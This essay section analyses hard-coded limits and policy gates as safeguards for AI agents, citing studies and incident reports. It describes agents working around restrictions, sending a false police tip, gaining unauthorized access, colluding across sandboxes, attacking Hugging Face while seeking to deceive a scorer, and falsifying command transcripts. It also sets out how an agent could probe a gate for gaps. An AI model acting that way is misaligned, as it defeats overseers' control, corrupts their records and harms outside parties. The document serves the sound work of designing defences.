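The sixth premise of the independence argument is that the controller cannot act to defeat the rule. This holds for a worn breaker in a reactor, which cannot search for gaps in the protection system. It may not hold for a software agent that runs commands to complete a task, because the agent may respond to a blocked command by trying another way to get the same result. If it finds one, the rule fails when people need it.

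The word "tripwire" came into AI safety largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used it for a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts the system down if they show signs of dangerous activity. One example is a socket that looks like an internet connection but cuts the power when the system tries to use it. Bostrom thought tripwires could give some protection while developers were still building a system. He doubted that they could restrain a full superintelligence, because people could hardly be sure that it would not find a way around any tripwire they devised.

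An agent doesn't have to be superintelligent for that doubt to apply. It only has to find one gap that the rule's designers overlooked.

### Inside and outside the agent's reach

Suppose a company uses an agent to order spare parts and wants to limit its spending to $500 a day. The company could put the limit in any of these places:

| Where the limit is | How the agent could exceed it |
|---|---|
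| A sentence in the agent's instructions | Ignore or misread the sentence |
| A settings file on the computer where the agent runs commands | Edit the file |
| A program on another computer that forwards the agent's orders | Break into that computer, or order some other way |
| The bank that issued the payment card | Defeat the bank's security, or pay some other way |

A spending limit written in the agent's instructions isn't a tripwire, because the learned controller itself determines whether the instruction has any effect. A program that reads the limit from a settings file is a tripwire, but even with perfect code it protects nothing if the agent can change the limit from 500 to 5,000. A limit enforced by the bank holds whatever happens on the company's computers.

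Even a $500 limit enforced by the bank applies only to the bank's own card. If the agent can also order on invoice, it can spend more than $500 without triggering the limit. The simplest remedy is to give the agent no other means of payment, since withholding a password or account leaves less to protect than granting access with a rule about when to use it.

### How a policy layer works

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "cancel reservation 4821" that ordinary software carries out. A policy layer checks each call before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four small checks of this kind, which they call gates, on simulated airline customer service. One gate blocks cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, using the fare, the time of booking, any insurance and whether the customer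 has already flown part of the trip. A simplified version might be:

$$\text{allow} = \text{nothing flown} \;\land\; (\text{booked within 24 hours} \,\lor\, \text{refundable fare} \,\lor\, \text{insured})$$

Say a customer claims to have booked this morning and asks to cancel. The agent accepts the claim and sends the cancellation call. The gate looks up the reservation, which is three days old, non-refundable and uninsured, so it rejects the call and returns the reason. The agent can then offer the customer something else.

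Without the gate, the cancellation would go through, because the airline's tool checks that the request is well formed and that the reservation exists but leaves the agent to apply the policy. No error message appears, and the agent may report success. In Reddy and colleagues' tests of a cheap model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

The gate uses no language model and changes no records. It can apply only those parts of a policy that depend on recorded facts. If the airline also allowed cancellation for illness, the gate could not check whether the customer was ill. And if the agent had another tool that could mark a reservation as insured, the agent could make any unflown booking eligible for cancellation, much as false sensor readings can cause a braking rule to give the wrong result.

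Reddy and colleagues also made their gates fail open, so a call goes ahead if the gate crashes. That keeps a bug in a gate from blocking legitimate requests. Railway signals do the opposite and turn red on a fault. Failing closed in this way is much safer with an agent that looks for gaps, because any request that crashes a fail-open gate gets through.

### Harm prevented and tasks lost

A rule that vetoes actions might be expected to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the airline tests it increased them, because a run counts as a success only if the reservations end up in the right state:

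| | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Cheap model, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Cheap model, 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Stronger model, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain for the cheap model. The gain for the stronger model is less certain because it was measured with five runs per task, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no gain to 20 percentage points. Reddy and colleagues also found that gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own conditions.

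Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Another gate was correct in only 5% of its refusals. The overall success rate does not show this difference, so a company that relied on it to justify installing all four gates would include one whose refusals are usually wrong.

*NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that compiles written policies into gates, reports that violations per action fell by a factor of 26 in an airline setting and 4.5 in a retail one. The retail gates missed 40 violations, 21 of which involved two policy clauses that the compiled rules had left out. If the rules had covered those clauses perfectly, the retail reduction would have been about ninefold. This is another example of the missing-hazard problem, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly warns that a deterministic rule can be wrong or lack an exception.

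The requirement to get the customer's confirmation before making a change accounted for 61% of the blocked calls in *NOMOS*'s airline tests and 84% in retail. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes rules verified with the proof language Lean. Those rules stopped 572 calls that lacked proper authority, 338 of them because the customer had not confirmed the change. They also stopped 551 invalid calls, mostly by telephone-company agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device. Many of these were probably harmless mistakes, so a count of blocked calls can overstate the harm prevented.

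In other tests, an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), crafted inputs led to malicious tool calls in 98% of cases. Enforcing a policy restored some of the usefulness that agents lost under attack, because the refusal message helped the model return to its proper task.

The rules may still be needed as models improve. The stronger airline model broke the policy less often, triggering a gate in 43 of 250 runs, compared with 83 for the cheap one. But in *LEANGUARD*'s tests without a guard, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 74.4% on one with 9 billion. A more capable model may be better at carrying out the instructions it accepts, including an attacker's.

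These results concern agents that made mistakes or followed someone else's malicious instructions, so they provide little evidence about an agent that tries to change or disable the restriction itself.

### Anthropic's review of unintended actions

Some agents have worked around restrictions while pursuing ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction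 instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

In the best-known case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The restriction also depended on the model's cooperation. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This rule was cruder, but it was outside the model's control.

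The case of the web-page tool is more troubling for tripwires. The tool's limits were built in, so they did not depend on Claude's cooperation, but Claude left them in place and found a route they did not cover.

A barrier can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, after its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

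Anthropic notes in the same assessment that the models kept to the exercises they were given, never hid evidence and in some cases tried to stop. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that agents will attack a working barrier, but they do show that a model's own caution may provide little protection when the barrier is absent. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A short script that regularly tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment could have revealed the fault, just as a proper test of Salem's breakers would have revealed their fault.

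### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

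Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment for running commands, but the agents communicated through a shared repository that supplied them with software packages. The repository was not built to keep its users apart, so the separate sandboxes could not isolate the agents.

The agents' belief in a check that did not exist seems to have made matters worse. Within hours, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also examine how they had got the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. This led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for information about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any such examination, and the first method would have worked. Using it would have spoiled some test scores, but trying to get around the imagined check harmed another company.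 Engineers should not assume that an agent will do something harmless after a rule blocks it, though one episode can't show that checks generally backfire.

The agents had mixed success in tampering with the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them alter the source from which OpenAI produced its transcripts. Keeping that source elsewhere evidently helped. However, some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that executed their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such false entries, though all of these entries were apparently small tests. A policy gate that checked only the displayed command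 would have approved a different command from the one that ran.

METR did not investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and its investigation covered only the period up to 13 July. Its findings therefore cannot be used to calculate what share of the agents' attempts the external barriers stopped. An account of a successful attack will also contain more about the barriers that failed than about those that held.

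### Barriers that held

Properly configured barriers have held in other tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary of the company's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

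Developers can also train agents to test their barriers less often. Suppose a new model tries to cross a boundary in 4% of test scenarios, down from 40% for its predecessor. The controller has improved and the tripwire is needed less often, but this does not show that the tripwire would catch the remaining attempts. They might be careless ones that any barrier would stop, or ones where the model had found a way past the barrier.

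### Whether a hard rule escapes shared failure modes

Developers of advanced AI increasingly rely on several imperfect protections at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far the methods for making AI systems pursue the intended aims would fail under the same conditions. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, all ten would fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

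Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are easy to use with current models: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. They judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions: a large or sudden growth in capability, a model that pretends to share human aims, narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour, work that is as hard to judge as to do, and good behaviour that doesn't carry over from training. They call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't measure how strongly the failures are correlated, but the shared conditions are a good reason not to multiply the methods' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

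The comparison leaves out monitoring, so it does not assess hard-coded rules. The same seven conditions can be applied to the bank's $500 limit:

| Condition | Would it defeat the bank's limit? |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Only if the limit blocks too much useful work |
| Capabilities grow very far or suddenly | Possibly, if the agent can defeat the bank or find another way to pay |
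| The model pretends to share human aims | No, because the limit does not depend on its aims |
| AI systems collude | Yes, if every agent has its own limit |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | No, though the agent may reach the limit more often |
| Work is as hard to judge as to do | No, because comparing two amounts is easy |
| Good behaviour doesn't carry over from training | No, because nobody trained the limit |

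The hard-coded spending limit depends on only one of the five conditions that the cheap training methods all need, which is a strong reason to use it alongside them. An instruction telling the agent to spend no more than $500 would depend on nearly all five, because it works only as well as the training does.

Growth in capability can still defeat both human supervision and hard-coded limits, because an agent that becomes too clever for people to supervise may also become able to hack its way to the program that enforces a limit. Collusion between agents is easier to deal with. If 1,200 agents each have a limit of $500 a day, together they can spend $600,000 a day, but the company can ask the bank for a single limit on the whole account.

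A model that pretends to be safe could also weaken its external limits indirectly. If it behaves perfectly in every test, managers may see no reason to pay for those limits or to keep checking that they work.

### When the agent chooses the demands

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) describes demands that arise at random. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of forbidden request and a gate blocks all but one of them. If the agent makes forbidden requests at random, the gate's pfd is 1 in 10,000. But an agent that tries each kind in turn will find the gap after about 5,000 attempts on average. From then on it can use the gap every time, which raises the pfd to 1 even though the gate hasn't changed.

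Agents that share what they learn succeed sooner. The 1,200 agents on the message board would need at most nine attempts each. Similarly, in July one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others adopted it within hours.

Littlewood and Rushby's argument about possible perfection still partly applies. They already assume that a faulty rule fails whenever the controller does, which is roughly what happens once an agent has found the fault. But they also assume that the controller misbehaves equally often whether or not the rule has a fault, which is not true of an agent that oversteps only after finding one. A cautious assessor would assume that the agent always oversteps if it can. The risk is then at most the probability that the rule has a fault the agent can find. If that probability is 1 in 100, it stays 1 in 100 however many attempts the agent makes,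 but the controller's own reliability no longer reduces the risk further. The assessor would also have to count every route around the rule as a fault, and revise the probability for each more capable agent.

This favours rules that leave few gaps for an agent to find. A computer with no network connection has fewer gaps than one that can reach only a short list of permitted websites, which has fewer than one with a list of forbidden websites. Banning everything that isn't on a short list prevents more useful work, but the designers don't have to foresee each way of doing harm.

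A rule can also limit how many times an agent can try to find a gap in the gate. If the gate suspends an agent after three refusals, a single agent has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the gap by trial and error. For 1,200 agents that share their results, the chance rises to 36%, so the gate should count refusals across all of them. Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is learned, but a hand-written rule could trigger the same response.

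The airline gates give a reason when they refuse a call, which helps an agent correct an honest mistake but also helps an agent that is looking for a way around the gates. A designer might explain routine refusals, such as those for a missing confirmation, and suspend the agent without explanation when it tries to reach its own settings.

Limits on damage keep most of their value even when the agent is hostile. Under the bank's $500 daily limit, the agent could still waste $500 every day on parts nobody needs, but it could not empty the account in an afternoon. The company would not need to estimate how likely the agent was to try.
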